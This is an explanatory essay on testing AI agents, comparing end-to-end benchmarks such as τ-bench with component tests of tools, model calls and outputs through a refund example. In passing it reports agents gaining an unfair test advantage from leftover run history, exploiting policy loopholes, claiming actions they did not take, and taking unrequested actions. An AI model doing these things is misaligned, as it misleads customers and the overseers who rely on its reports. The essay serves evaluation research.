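# Testing AI agents in parts and as a whole, and keeping the tests hidden

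## The parts of an agent and the ways of testing them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by looking things up, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent passed each one. The usual result is the share of tasks passed. That score depends on the model, but also on the software around it, the tools, the simulated world in which the agent works and the marking rule, so test designers have to decide what to measure. Because developers adjust their agents to score well, someone also has to decide who may see the test.

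### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent with two tools. A tool is any function or service that the agent can call. The search tool looks through the shop's policies and order records. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount and sends the money back. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her money back. The kettle cost £40 and was part of a £65 order that also included a toaster. Shop policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and the parcel came 12 days ago. The right result is one refund of £40.

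The model only takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold in some sources), does everything else, including accessing the shop's database. The harness assembles the prompt from the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool, sends it to the model and parses the output. If the output contains a request to search, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a final reply. A good run here might have two searches, one refund call and a message to the customer. The run's trace is the full record of every message, tool call and tool output. "Agent" means the model and the harness working together, as it does in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers.

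A test adds two more parts, the environment and the grader. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. Here it consists of a copy of the shop's database and, usually, a second language model that plays the customer from written instructions. The grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's guide distinguishes what the agent says at the end, such as that a flight is booked, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the kettle, the grader checks the database afterwards for a single refund of £40.

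τ-bench, a well-known benchmark, works in much this way. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it, the agent talks to simulated customers of a shop or an airline, some of its tools query a database and others change it, and the grader compares the final database with a target. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), and the grader also checks that the agent's replies contain any information the customer asked for.

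### Where each part can fail

A fault in any of these parts can cost the customer her £40. The model might pass the order total, £65, to the refund tool, or accept a claim it should have checked. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to an invented bank and attributes about 4% of the failures to accepting such claims. In one task, the system reports that a dispute is still under review, the customer then claims that all her disputes have gone through, and many agents pay out the credits.

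The harness fails in different ways. Its parser may reject a sensible refund request because the request is in the wrong format. In a long conversation, the harness may drop old material, including the refund policy, to save space. It may also retry a slow refund call that had already worked, so the customer is refunded twice and gets £80.

An agent's tools can also cause errors. If the search tool returns last year's policy, with a 10-day limit, the model will refuse a refund that the customer is owed, even though it reasoned correctly from the policy it was given. The final database looks the same as it would if the model had made a bad decision, so someone has to read the trace to tell which happened.

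The environment can also go wrong, as when a simulated customer gives a false order number. Shi and colleagues had annotators check 194 conversations for errors that could make even a correct agent fail, and they found such errors in only 4. This suggests that the simulator usually follows its instructions, but not that it behaves like a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. Data left over from earlier runs can also distort results. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from previous attempts. Time limits can affect results too. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, moved every task to a flat eight-hour limit in version 4.0, after which the strongest models rarely or never ran out of time.

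Newcomers are least likely to suspect the grader. Suppose the kettle had arrived 90 days ago. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its shop tasks.

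Graders also fail agents that should have passed. HAL, a leaderboard run at Princeton, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Its *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set gives examples, such as answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights the policy forbids it to cancel. The best accuracy on HAL's page for all 50 tasks is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on the 26 sound tasks. The excluded tasks may also have been harder, which would explain some of the gap, but faulty keys must account for a good part of it. Repairs since then have not caught everything. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, still lists unsolvable tasks among the original's limitations.

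Anthropic reports a more extreme case, in which its Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Because the grader and harness changed together, it is unknown how much each change raised the score.

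### Component tests and end-to-end benchmarks

Software engineers have long had names for tests of different sizes. Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter on keeping large services running, describes three. A unit test checks the smallest separable piece of a program, such as one function, in isolation. An integration test checks several pieces together, often with a mock (a simple stand-in with precisely specified behaviour) replacing a cumbersome part such as a database. A system test checks the whole program. Unit tests usually take milliseconds on a laptop, while a test that needs a complete server can take minutes or hours. Testers' professional bodies call the lowest level "component testing", as in ASTQB's *Test Levels and Test Types*. Engineers have never fully agreed on how many tests of each size to write. The essay *Test Pyramid* treats high-level tests as a second line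 of defence, because a failure there reveals both a bug and a missing or incorrect unit test. Graves explains in *Larger Testing* that Google runs large tests anyway because mocks gradually stop matching the things they imitate and a unit test covers only what its author thought of.

The same ladder works for agents, except that a model's output varies from run to run. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues from BMW and Amazon Web Services deal with this by mocking the model (*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, 2026). Their example is an agent that answers questions about events in Munich. They first test the event-search tool alone. Next they replace the model with scripted outputs and check that the agent calls the tool with the right city and date. They run the complete agent only when those tests pass.

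A component test examines one part of the agent while the other parts are absent, replaced by stand-ins or held fixed. For example, a test of the shop's search tool might submit the query "refund damaged goods" and check that it returns the current policy. This test doesn't need a model. An end-to-end benchmark runs the whole conversation about the kettle, and many others like it, and scores only whether the agent reached the required result.

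The stand-in can also replace the tool, to find out what the rest of the agent could do with a perfect one. Shi and colleagues did this at their invented bank, whose agents must search some 700 documents to learn the rules. They ran the agents with various search tools and then again with the necessary documents already in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 24.7% with its best search tool to 39.7% with no need to search. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.5% to 32.7%. Search was therefore costing one model about twice as much as the other, and both still failed most tasks with the right documents in front of them. (The levels are out of date, since by December 2026 the best score that Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page listed for these banking tasks was 51.3%.)

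End-to-end scores also vary between runs, so testers repeat each task. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 cubed). The second figure is probably more useful to a shop that wants every customer to get the same treatment.

Suppose the shop's developers install a faster search tool, and this new tool returns the old policy. The kettle task, which passed last week, now fails. This is a regression, a failure in something that worked before a change. Anthropic advises developers to keep a set of tasks that the agent already handles, with a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop is a warning. Developers can also divide the tasks into slices, groups that each test one part of the agent or one kind of request, and score each slice separately. Refunds for damaged goods could be one slice and changes of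 address another. If the refund slice is small, its score can fall sharply while the total score hardly changes, which is known as masking.

A hidden test set consists of tasks or answers that neither the agent nor its developers can see. Without one, developers who know the shop's kettle task can keep rewording the prompt until the agent passes it, though the agent may be no better with any other customer. This is tuning to the test, which raises the score on particular items more than the ability behind it. Contamination, in which test items or their answers end up in a model's training data, has a similar effect without anyone intending it. One way to look for either problem is to give the agent a comparable hidden test and subtract its hidden score from its visible score. The difference is the public-hidden gap.

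### What a score compares

In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that if two language models score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark, the four-point difference has no definite meaning until the evaluator declares two things. The first is the candidate, meaning the thing being compared, with a list of its components. The second is whether everything outside the candidate stays fixed or varies according to a plan announced in advance.

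If both models ran in the same harness, with the same prompts, tools and budget, the four points support a claim about the models within that harness. If each model ran in an agent that its developers had optimised separately, the four points belong to the complete agents, and the score cannot show how much is due to the model. If the evaluator varied the conditions on purpose, the evaluation tests whether a result holds up across them, which Zhu and colleagues call robustness. The choice of harness can matter. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 is just ahead of Claude Fable 5 when each runs in its maker's harness and behind it in a shared one, though both differences are within the margins of error.

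Two kinds of candidate and two kinds of condition make four classes of comparison. For the shop they would look like this:

| Candidate | Outside conditions stay fixed | Outside conditions vary by plan |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Two models take turns in the shop's harness, with the same prompts, tools and customers | One model runs in several harnesses, or with several prompts |
| A complete agent | The shop's agent and a rival's, each with its own harness and prompts, face the same customers | The shop's agent faces ruder customers, or a slower database |

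The same change can fall into different cells, depending on what is being tested. A new prompt tests a model's robustness, because the prompt is outside the model, but it turns a complete agent into a new candidate, because the prompt is part of the agent. Any systematic difference that is neither part of the candidate nor part of the plan is a confound. Zhu and colleagues compare this to motor racing, where engineers can measure an engine on a test bench but cannot credit a faster Formula 1 lap to the engine alone.

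One objection to a common harness is that it favours one design of agent and gives no credit for better planning or memory. Zhu and colleagues answer with two rankings, one of complete agents, where such improvements count, and one of models, where planning and memory are held fixed. They also concede that no shared harness is neutral, since it may suit one family of models better than another. This is a bigger problem than they acknowledge, because no single harness can show which model is better in general, however carefully the evaluator describes it.

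Still, the core of the argument is about what a comparison can support, and it is hard to see how an experiment could overturn it. The argument also covers a case that the four classes leave out. If the shop keeps its model and harness and swaps only the search tool, the tool is the candidate, and the change in score measures the tool's effect only in that agent.

The shop can declare a candidate and still not know which candidate to test, and people disagree about whether developers should test the parts or the whole. Anthropic recommends that developers "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because customers care only whether the refund arrives and agents find good routes that no test designer foresaw. But if the refund doesn't arrive, developers can't tell from that result alone which part broke.

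The other dispute, over whether developers should be able to see the tests, concerns tuning as well as contamination. Zhu and colleagues expressly leave contamination aside. Outsiders can find errors in the answer keys of public tasks, as they did with τ-bench's airline tasks, but hidden tasks are harder to tune an agent to. Both disputes arise when developers receive results from a hidden test. A separate score for damaged goods would lead the shop's developers to the broken search tool, but it would also help them tune the agent to the hidden refund tasks.

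## The case for judging the whole agent by its results

People who favour end-to-end benchmarks start from the customer with the cracked kettle, who wants her £40 back and doesn't mind whether the agent looked up the policy before the order or after it. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the 2026 release of τ-bench, still grades its banking tasks by the final database, however clumsy the conversation was. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that comparing two databases leaves no room for a grader's opinion.

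### Many routes to the same result

A test could prescribe the route instead. For the kettle, it might require a policy search, then an order search, then a refund call, and fail any agent that did otherwise. Such a test would fail agents that took good routes its designers hadn't foreseen, as Anthropic warns, and it can also penalise progress. On the banking tasks, Shi and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 made 19.4 searches per task and the later GPT-5.5 made 9.1, while the share of tasks passed at the first try rose by 12 percentage points. A test that required the older model's searches would have counted some of that improvement as failure.

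Anthropic's guide illustrates the point with a flight-booking task from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. A simulated passenger wants to change the flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. The policy does let passengers change cabin, and it lets those in higher cabins change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight. The grader failed this solution, though the guide calls it better for the user.

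The example supports this case less than it seems to. The answer key required a refusal, which is a result, and didn't list tool calls that the agent had to make. The agent therefore failed because of its result, not its route. It is also debatable whether the agent deserved to pass. It got the passenger what she wanted, but Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical document about the model, that such solutions conflicted with the policy's apparent intent, and that the model stopped using them once the policy ruled out every path to a change.

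Faulty answer keys can distort a comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1% and 70% on the original airline tasks, and 87.8% and 77.4% after Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other faults. Designers evidently fail to foresee what agents will do whether they are writing down steps or results, but a list of steps gives them more to get wrong.

### Tools that work as code but not for an agent

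The argument also applies to tools. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents* begins by contrasting them with ordinary functions. A function called by another program handles the same request the same way every time, whereas a model given a tool may call it, answer from memory, ask the customer a question or misunderstand what the tool is for. How much the tool helps therefore depends on how the model interprets its name, description and output.

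A tool that returns every contact in an address book may have flawless code and still suit a model poorly. An ordinary program can run through the list with little computation, but a model has to read every entry, which uses up the limited amount of text it can handle at once. A tool that searches for one name works much better for a model. Anthropic also found that Claude made fewer retrieval mistakes when tools returned readable names instead of long random identifiers. Even marking related tools with a prefix rather than a suffix changed the scores, and the effect varied from model to model. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP*, a guide to connecting agents with other software, recommends one tool that turns a message thread into a ticket over four smaller tools that the agent would have to chain together.

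Claude's web-search tool had this kind of fault at launch. The model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. The search engine was handling the queries correctly, so the tool would have passed a test that used sensible queries and no model. Anthropic fixed the problem by rewriting the tool's description.

Other faults appear only when tools are used together. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a team of agents that can reach GitHub, a site where programmers store code, through a web browser, a command line or a dedicated tool. If one agent switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version. Permission to use the dedicated tool doesn't carry over to the browser either. The team could therefore fail even if each agent did its own job efficiently.

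### Anthropic's method for evaluating tools

Anthropic's guide to tools describes how to improve them by running a whole agent. After trying a prototype by hand, developers write tasks based on real use that need several tool calls, sometimes dozens. "Schedule a meeting with Jane next week", with her address supplied, is a weak task. A stronger one also asks the agent to attach the notes from the last planning meeting and reserve a room. Another weak task tells the agent to search the payment logs for a particular customer number and event. In the stronger version, the customer complains of three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether anyone else was affected. The weak version nearly specifies the tool call, so it provides little evidence of whether a model can work out which tool it needs.

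Each task needs an outcome that a grader can check, by exact comparison or with a second model as judge. The grader shouldn't reject a right answer over its punctuation. Developers may also list the tools they expect the agent to use, but Anthropic warns against specifying too much.

The harness for these tests is deliberately little more than a basic loop of model and tool calls. The developers instruct the model to write down its reasoning and any feedback on the tools. Besides accuracy, they record running time, the number of tool calls, the amount of text processed and the number of tool errors. These records can help them decide what to fix. Many calls with invalid inputs suggest that a tool's description is unclear, and many redundant calls suggest that the tool returns its results in portions of the wrong size.

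Next, the developers give the traces to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which revises the tools. They then repeat the test. The guide recommends that people also read the raw traces, because what a model leaves out of its feedback can matter more than what it includes.

Finally, the developers run the revised tools on held-out tasks, which played no part in the revisions. Anthropic did this with its internal tools for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Asana, a project-management service. On the held-out tasks, the tools that Claude had optimised scored higher than the ones people had written. This is good evidence that end-to-end results can guide the repair of a part, provided developers don't consult the held-out tasks so often that they tune to those too. But Claude both revised the tools and used them, so some of the gain may not carry over to other models. Anthropic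 also didn't compare the method with component tests, so the result doesn't show that developers can do without such tests.

### Grading the final state

An exact comparison of databases is fair only if there is just one right final state. τ-bench scripts the customer's wishes closely for this reason. In the kettle task, the script would have to say that she wants a refund and won't take a replacement. Otherwise an agent could satisfy her and still leave the database in a state that differs from the target.

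The telecom tasks in τ²-bench use a looser check, which tests only the final state. The agent helps a simulated customer repair a phone connection, and the customer also has tools, such as the phone's settings. Barres and colleagues built each task from small faults. For every fault, they wrote a function that creates it (switching on airplane mode, say), the tool calls that repair it, and a check on the final state, such as whether the phone has service. They confirmed automatically that each task counts as solved after all the repairs and not before. The grader could also search the trace for the listed repairs, but it doesn't for these tasks.

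A check on a few conditions allows differences that an exact comparison would reject. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes such a case in the airline domain, where a check written in plain language accepted an agent's alternative solution but the database comparison rejected it.

### One success, or success every time

Judging by results also means deciding how many trials must succeed. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a pass^3 of 42% and a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. Pass^k suits the shop better, but a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works may care more about pass@k.

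Developers can't work out either measure from an agent's average score on a benchmark. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's shop tasks. It succeeded in 79% of trials, and it passed 92% of tasks at least once and 58% all four times. If it had had a 79% chance of passing every task, the last two figures would have been 99.8% and 39%. The real figures are closer together because the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, so repeating those tasks changes little.

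Progress can also look different depending on the measure. On the banking tasks, the best pass^1 rose by about half, from 25.5% with GPT-5.2 to 37.4% with GPT-5.5, while pass^4 more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%.

### Good results from bad conduct

An agent can leave the database in the correct state and still mislead the customer. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check the traces of three models' successful τ-bench runs for six kinds of fault, including false statements about policy, invented details and claims to have done things the agent had not done. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one fault. On the shop tasks, Mistral Large 3 had a higher success rate than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% to 61%), but a lower one (16% to 27%) when only successes with none of these faults were counted. The researchers checked all 131 flagged successes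 in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

This is the most serious evidence against grading by the database alone. If the agent refunds the £40 but wrongly tells the customer that she has only 10 days to claim, she may not bother the next time something arrives broken.

Some violations matter less than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench broke at least one procedural rule. In 11 instances, the agent did a sum itself although the rules required a calculator tool. In one of these, it correctly added $248 and $259. Failing that run penalises a harmless violation, though a company might still insist on the calculator because the agent could get the next sum wrong.

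Someone who judges by results can respond by counting more things as results. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, also checks for unintended changes, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). ToolSandbox, another benchmark, checks for forbidden events as well as intermediate milestones. What a benchmark counts affects which safeguards developers keep. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), telling agents to ask for confirmation cut one class of unauthorised side effects by 52–71% for three models, but lowered task completion by 13–17 points. A benchmark that counted only completed goals would have shown only the drop in completion.

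Anthropic doesn't apply its own advice strictly either. Its guide to evaluations includes a sample grader for a refund that requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and send a confirmation, though the sample is meant to show the range of possible checks. A sensible version of the view would keep such rules where breaking them could hurt someone, and let the agent choose the order of its searches.

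### What it costs to find the fault

The main objection to outcome scores is still that they don't show developers what to repair. The usual reply is that developers can read the trace, where they would see, for example, that a search tool had returned last year's policy. Shi and colleagues also found broader patterns when they examined thousands of traces from the banking tasks. Weak agents searched once at the start and never again, even when the customer raised something new. Many models did everything the task required but also took actions nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card.

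Developers can borrow the main idea of component testing and still score by results, by changing one part and running the whole agent again. Barres and colleagues gave the agent control of the customer's phone as well as its own tools, so that it no longer had to talk anyone through the repair. Success rates were around 20 points higher than when it had to guide a customer, so a large part of the difficulty was in communication.

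One round of τ-bench with four trials per task produces 660 traces, which would take a person 55 hours to read at five minutes each. Anthropic lists fatigue and uneven coverage among the drawbacks of reading traces. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading a sample, chosen partly for warning signs such as tool errors, runs close to the step limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Even a well-chosen sample will miss some rare faults.

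Models can read far more traces than people can. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the Princeton team used GPT-5 to analyse 2,184 traces. *Insights Generator* (2026) compares five systems that look for patterns across many traces. Their average cost ranged from about $5 to $44 per analysis, and they took 15 to 48 minutes to run. Most companies could afford that before each release, so price is a weak objection. A more serious concern is that the reader, human or model, may blame the wrong step.

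Developers also need permission to see the traces. A trace from a hidden test reveals far more about the test than a separate refund score would, because it contains the customer's request and everything the agent tried.

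## The case for testing tools on their own

After an agent fails, reading its trace can reveal the broken part. A component test can reveal it earlier. "Testing the tools" can mean three things. A code test runs the tool with no model. A call test checks which tool the model selects and with what arguments, often without running the tool. An output test compares what the tool returns with a known answer.

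### Code tests

In a code test, the tester sets the input and the data that the tool acts on, leaves the model out, and checks the effect. Many code tests check whether a tool meets its contract, a precise description of what the tool accepts and what it should do in response. A test of the shop's refund tool could start from a copy of the database in which order 1042 contains the £40 kettle and the £25 toaster. The test requests a £40 refund on that order, then sends the same request again, as a harness might after a slow reply. The tool passes if the database shows exactly one £40 refund.

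If the contract rules out duplicate payments, two refunds would prove that the tool breaks it, and the developers would have to fix the tool whichever model the shop uses. The test can't show whether a harness will ever send the request twice, or whether a model can tell from the tool's description when to use it.

StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, has thousands of tool actions to check. In *AI Agent Testing*, Agrawal describes checking that each action did what its contract specified before checking that agents could combine the actions.

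People who write such tests by hand miss the inputs they don't think of. Fuzzing addresses this by generating large numbers of odd inputs and recording which ones make the program fail. But most odd inputs are useless for testing an agent's tools, because no agent would send them. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-known fuzzer ran on one tool for several hours without producing any realistic cases.

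The paper's own program, also called ToolFuzz, first tests the tool directly with generated inputs in the format the tool expects, and keeps those that cause errors. A language model then writes a user request that would lead to such an input, and ToolFuzz gives the request to an agent to see whether the error happens again. In the paper's example, a map-search tool rejects any query of 100 characters or more, a limit its description doesn't mention.

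ToolFuzz also looks for wrong answers that cause no error. It has no answer key, so it makes the same request in several wordings. An agent that asked the map tool for a "grocery store near San Jose" got no results, while "supermarket near San Jose, USA" returned ten. ToolFuzz reports a problem only if the agent's tool calls differ, the results differ and a second model finds that the answer doesn't match what it expected. Milev and colleagues checked the 1,156 requests that ToolFuzz had flagged for wrong answers and still found that 534 (46%) were false alarms. The search for errors produced no false alarms. A team could therefore let the error reports block a release automatically, but a person would have to review the wrong-answer reports.

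### Call tests

A call test puts the model in a prepared situation and checks its next tool call. For the kettle, the prompt would contain the shop's instructions, the descriptions of both tools, the customer's message, her order record and the current policy. The model passes if it requests one refund of £40 on order 1042, and fails if it requests £65. The test doesn't run the refund tool, so no money moves. The tester can change only the model while keeping the prompt and parser fixed, or change only a tool's description while keeping the model fixed.

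The best-known collection of call tests is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that its grader compares calls by their parsed structure, known as an abstract syntax tree. It checks the function's name and arguments, so differences in spacing don't matter. This method scales easily to thousands of functions because nobody has to build a working version of each one. Some items test whether a model refrains from calling an unsuitable tool. In one, reproduced on EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, a user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available tool calculates body mass index, so the right response is to call nothing. An older benchmark, T-Eval, scored six tool-use skills separately, including planning and reviewing a tool's reply.

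BFCL has since grown beyond call tests. About 71% of the 5,106 items in version 4 are single requests, but they make up only 30% of the overall score, according to the weights in *ImproveAnyTask* (2026). Longer conversations with simulated services count for another 30%, and web search and memory for 40%. The separate category scores are therefore more useful to developers who want to know about a model's calls, because the overall score can change for many other reasons.

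A model can fail a call test because of the software around it, so a developer who sees only the score might discard a model that works. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, scored 0% or 96% on the same BFCL category, depending on the software that formatted its prompts and parsed its output. In the failing arrangement, 166 of 200 responses contained a call in a format that BFCL accepts, but the parser recognised none of them. Replacing the prompt template or the parser alone didn't help, but replacing both let the software read 196 of the 200.

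The answer key or the grader may also be at fault. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, checked 945 tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, and found that the stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of them. The program that wrote the tasks had often picked details such as the product number a second time instead of copying them from the request. For BFCL itself, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 200 verdicts on one model, and the experts disagreed with 40. (Vaghasiya and colleagues offer a rival benchmark.)

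Even a sound call test can't show whether the tool works, or whether the agent would notice a bad call and correct it.

### Output tests

A search tool can run without errors and still miss the page that matters. To test for this, developers use a fixed set of queries and documents, and people mark which documents are relevant to each query. The tool's recall is the share of the relevant documents that it returns. If the decision about the kettle depends on two policy pages and the tool finds one, its recall for that query is 50%. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents, makes this kind of score possible by using a fixed collection of documents.

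The refund tool can have an output test too. If its reply includes the balance that the shop could still refund on the order, developers could compare its replies for 200 past orders with balances worked out by an accountant. After the kettle refund, the balance for order 1042 should be £25. For this tool, the output test is much like a code test, because every reply is either right or wrong. The difference between the two tests matters more for search, where a tool can meet its contract and still give poor results.

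If the answer key is right, a failed test proves that the tool gave bad information for that input. The agent might still have succeeded, since a model may search again in better words. A pass doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded, since the invented bank's agents failed even when they had the right documents.

### Cheap, repeatable and specific

The first reason to test parts separately is speed. Code tests are as quick as other unit tests, and call tests need a model but still don't take long. For the small models in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), 4,441 BFCL prompts, including the longer conversations, took about 45 minutes. A single end-to-end coding task can take hours. A team can therefore run component tests after every change and save the full benchmark for releases.

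Component tests also give steadier results. Gurram replayed 10,396 recorded calls to the simulated tools, and every output matched the original except for the dates in forecasts. By contrast, Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one model 23 times on the same 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, an end-to-end benchmark, and its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the agent and some from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria for each run.

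That much variation makes it hard to use a score to block faulty changes. If the shop rejected every change that lowered the score from one run to the next, it would reject about half of the harmless ones. Averaging many runs would help, but it would cost many times as much. A code test with a fixed input doesn't vary this way, and a call test varies less than a long conversation, in which early differences can grow.

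The main advantage of component tests is that they can show developers what to repair. For example, the faster search tool that returns last year's policy passes a code test, because it accepts every query and replies in the right format. The model passes the call test, because the tester has put the current policy in its prompt. But the search tool fails the output test, so the developers know where to look before any customer asks for a refund.

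An end-to-end score can also lead developers to blame the wrong part. Gurram found that agents reported results from tools they had never used in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this apparent dishonesty came from the harness. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. Developers could have found this with one script if they had tested the harness with scripted model outputs, as Kohl and colleagues do.

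Developers can also look for the faulty part in a trace by using a scorer that examines each stage. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) introduces faults into different stages of tool use. In a check of its automatic scorer, the scorer and human annotators agreed on the main error in 81% of the cases that could be compared. The scorer can therefore help developers decide what to investigate, but it could still point them to the wrong part about one time in five.

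### The missing signal in coding benchmarks

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this argument to benchmarks for coding agents. They write that many parts of an agent besides its model can affect its score, including its instructions, its tools and the automatic checks on its work. They note that one model's score on Terminal-Bench varies by more than 20 percentage points between harnesses. An end-to-end task can take hours and gives little information about which part to change. To find out, developers have to remove or replace one part at a time and rerun the benchmark, which multiplies the time required. Gorinova and colleagues expect developers to rely on intuition instead, and they want benchmarks to report scores for the parts alongside the total.

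In NS2, an open-source system built by Gorinova and colleagues, agents divide a feature request into smaller jobs, write the code and review it. One of the system's checks is mutation testing, which plants small bugs in the code to see whether the project's tests catch them. This measures the quality of the tests separately from the quality of the agent's code. The researchers would like similar measures of how much a set of written instructions helps an agent, or how well the agent follows a project's rules.

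All six authors work for Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in benchmarks that give such tools their own scores. One of the two methods they cite for testing written instructions on their own comes from Tessl's blog. They are still plainly right that one pass or fail can't identify which of several parts broke, which is the main step in their argument. But the paper has no experiment showing that developers improve an agent faster when they have component scores. It relies mainly on an analogy with ordinary software, where engineers use both unit tests and integration tests. The analogy works well for a refund tool, which has a precise contract, but less well for written instructions, because developers can't easily say what a correct result would be. Gorinova and colleagues call this the hardest open problem.

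Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, are more concerned with where such tests fit into a team's work. They propose a cycle of four steps:

1. Plan the evaluation around what users want, what the law requires and where the agent's design is most likely to fail.
2. Write the test cases, drawing on existing benchmarks, experts and generated examples. For a tax assistant, an expert might contribute a dispute over home-office deductions.
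3. Run the tests before release and keep monitoring the agent in use. Score the final results, but also the plans, retrieved documents and tool outputs along the way, so that an early error doesn't pass unnoticed into the answer.
4. Act on the results, either at once, for example by switching to another tool when one keeps failing, or in the next version. Failures in use also become new test cases.

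Xia and colleagues based this on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools and frameworks, most of which they found in a June 2024 search. They classify 89 of the academic sources as relying mainly on aggregate measures, 29 as scoring intermediate steps and 16 as doing both. They give the same three numbers for a different question, whether the sources evaluated models, whole systems or both, so one set may be a mistake. The case for the third step doesn't depend on these counts, because a team that scores tool outputs as well as final answers can see whether a wrong answer began with a wrong document.

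### When the stand-in is wrong

The drift between mocks and real services that Graves describes could cost the shop's customers money. Say the shop's developers test the refund tool with a mock of the payment company that takes amounts in pounds, and the real company then switches to pence. The tests still pass because the mock hasn't changed, but the customer with the kettle gets 40p instead of £40. In this case, passing tests can be worse than no tests, because they give the developers a reason not to check.

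One remedy is to run the same contract tests every night against both the mock and the payment company's test system. If the company changes its format, the tests against its system fail and the developers know to update the mock. This works only if the company offers a test system that behaves like the live one.

A newer approach replaces the mock with a language model that generates the tool's replies. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* page recommends this because live calls can expose personal data or trigger unintended actions, while fixed mocks break down in longer conversations. But Strands Agents is recommending its own product, and a model can produce a reply that the real service would never give. The replies may also vary between runs, which would reduce the repeatability that made component tests attractive.

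A simulated user can also behave unlike a real one, as in BFCL's longer conversations. In 400 of these, one request lacks a necessary detail or tool, and the model is supposed to ask about it or point out the problem. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the grader skips that turn, so a model isn't penalized for guessing there. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, and a model that asks again on the next turn instead of acting fails the whole item.

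To measure the decision that BFCL leaves out, Liu and Han paired 223 of these incomplete requests with complete versions. They scored each model by averaging how often it acted on the complete requests and how often it held back on the incomplete ones, so a model that always acts scores 50%. GPT-5.4 came first of seven models, with 80.7%, but sixth by BFCL's own score on the same incomplete requests.

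They then added one line to GPT-5.4's prompt, telling it to act without asking. The model's BFCL score in the category where the user leaves out a detail rose from 31.5% to 45%, and the share of incomplete requests it acted on doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%. Its overall accuracy in deciding when to act didn't detectably change, because it also acted on more of the complete requests. A shop that tuned its agent to raise this score could get an agent that guesses which order to refund.

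### Better scores that users never notice

Even with faithful stand-ins, a team can spend months improving a part that wasn't holding the agent back. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can get nearly everything right on BFCL's single calls and still fail its longer conversations. Raising that model's single-call score further is of little use. Xia and colleagues add that narrow tests rarely come with a meaningful pass mark, and that separate scores are hard to combine into a judgement of the whole agent.

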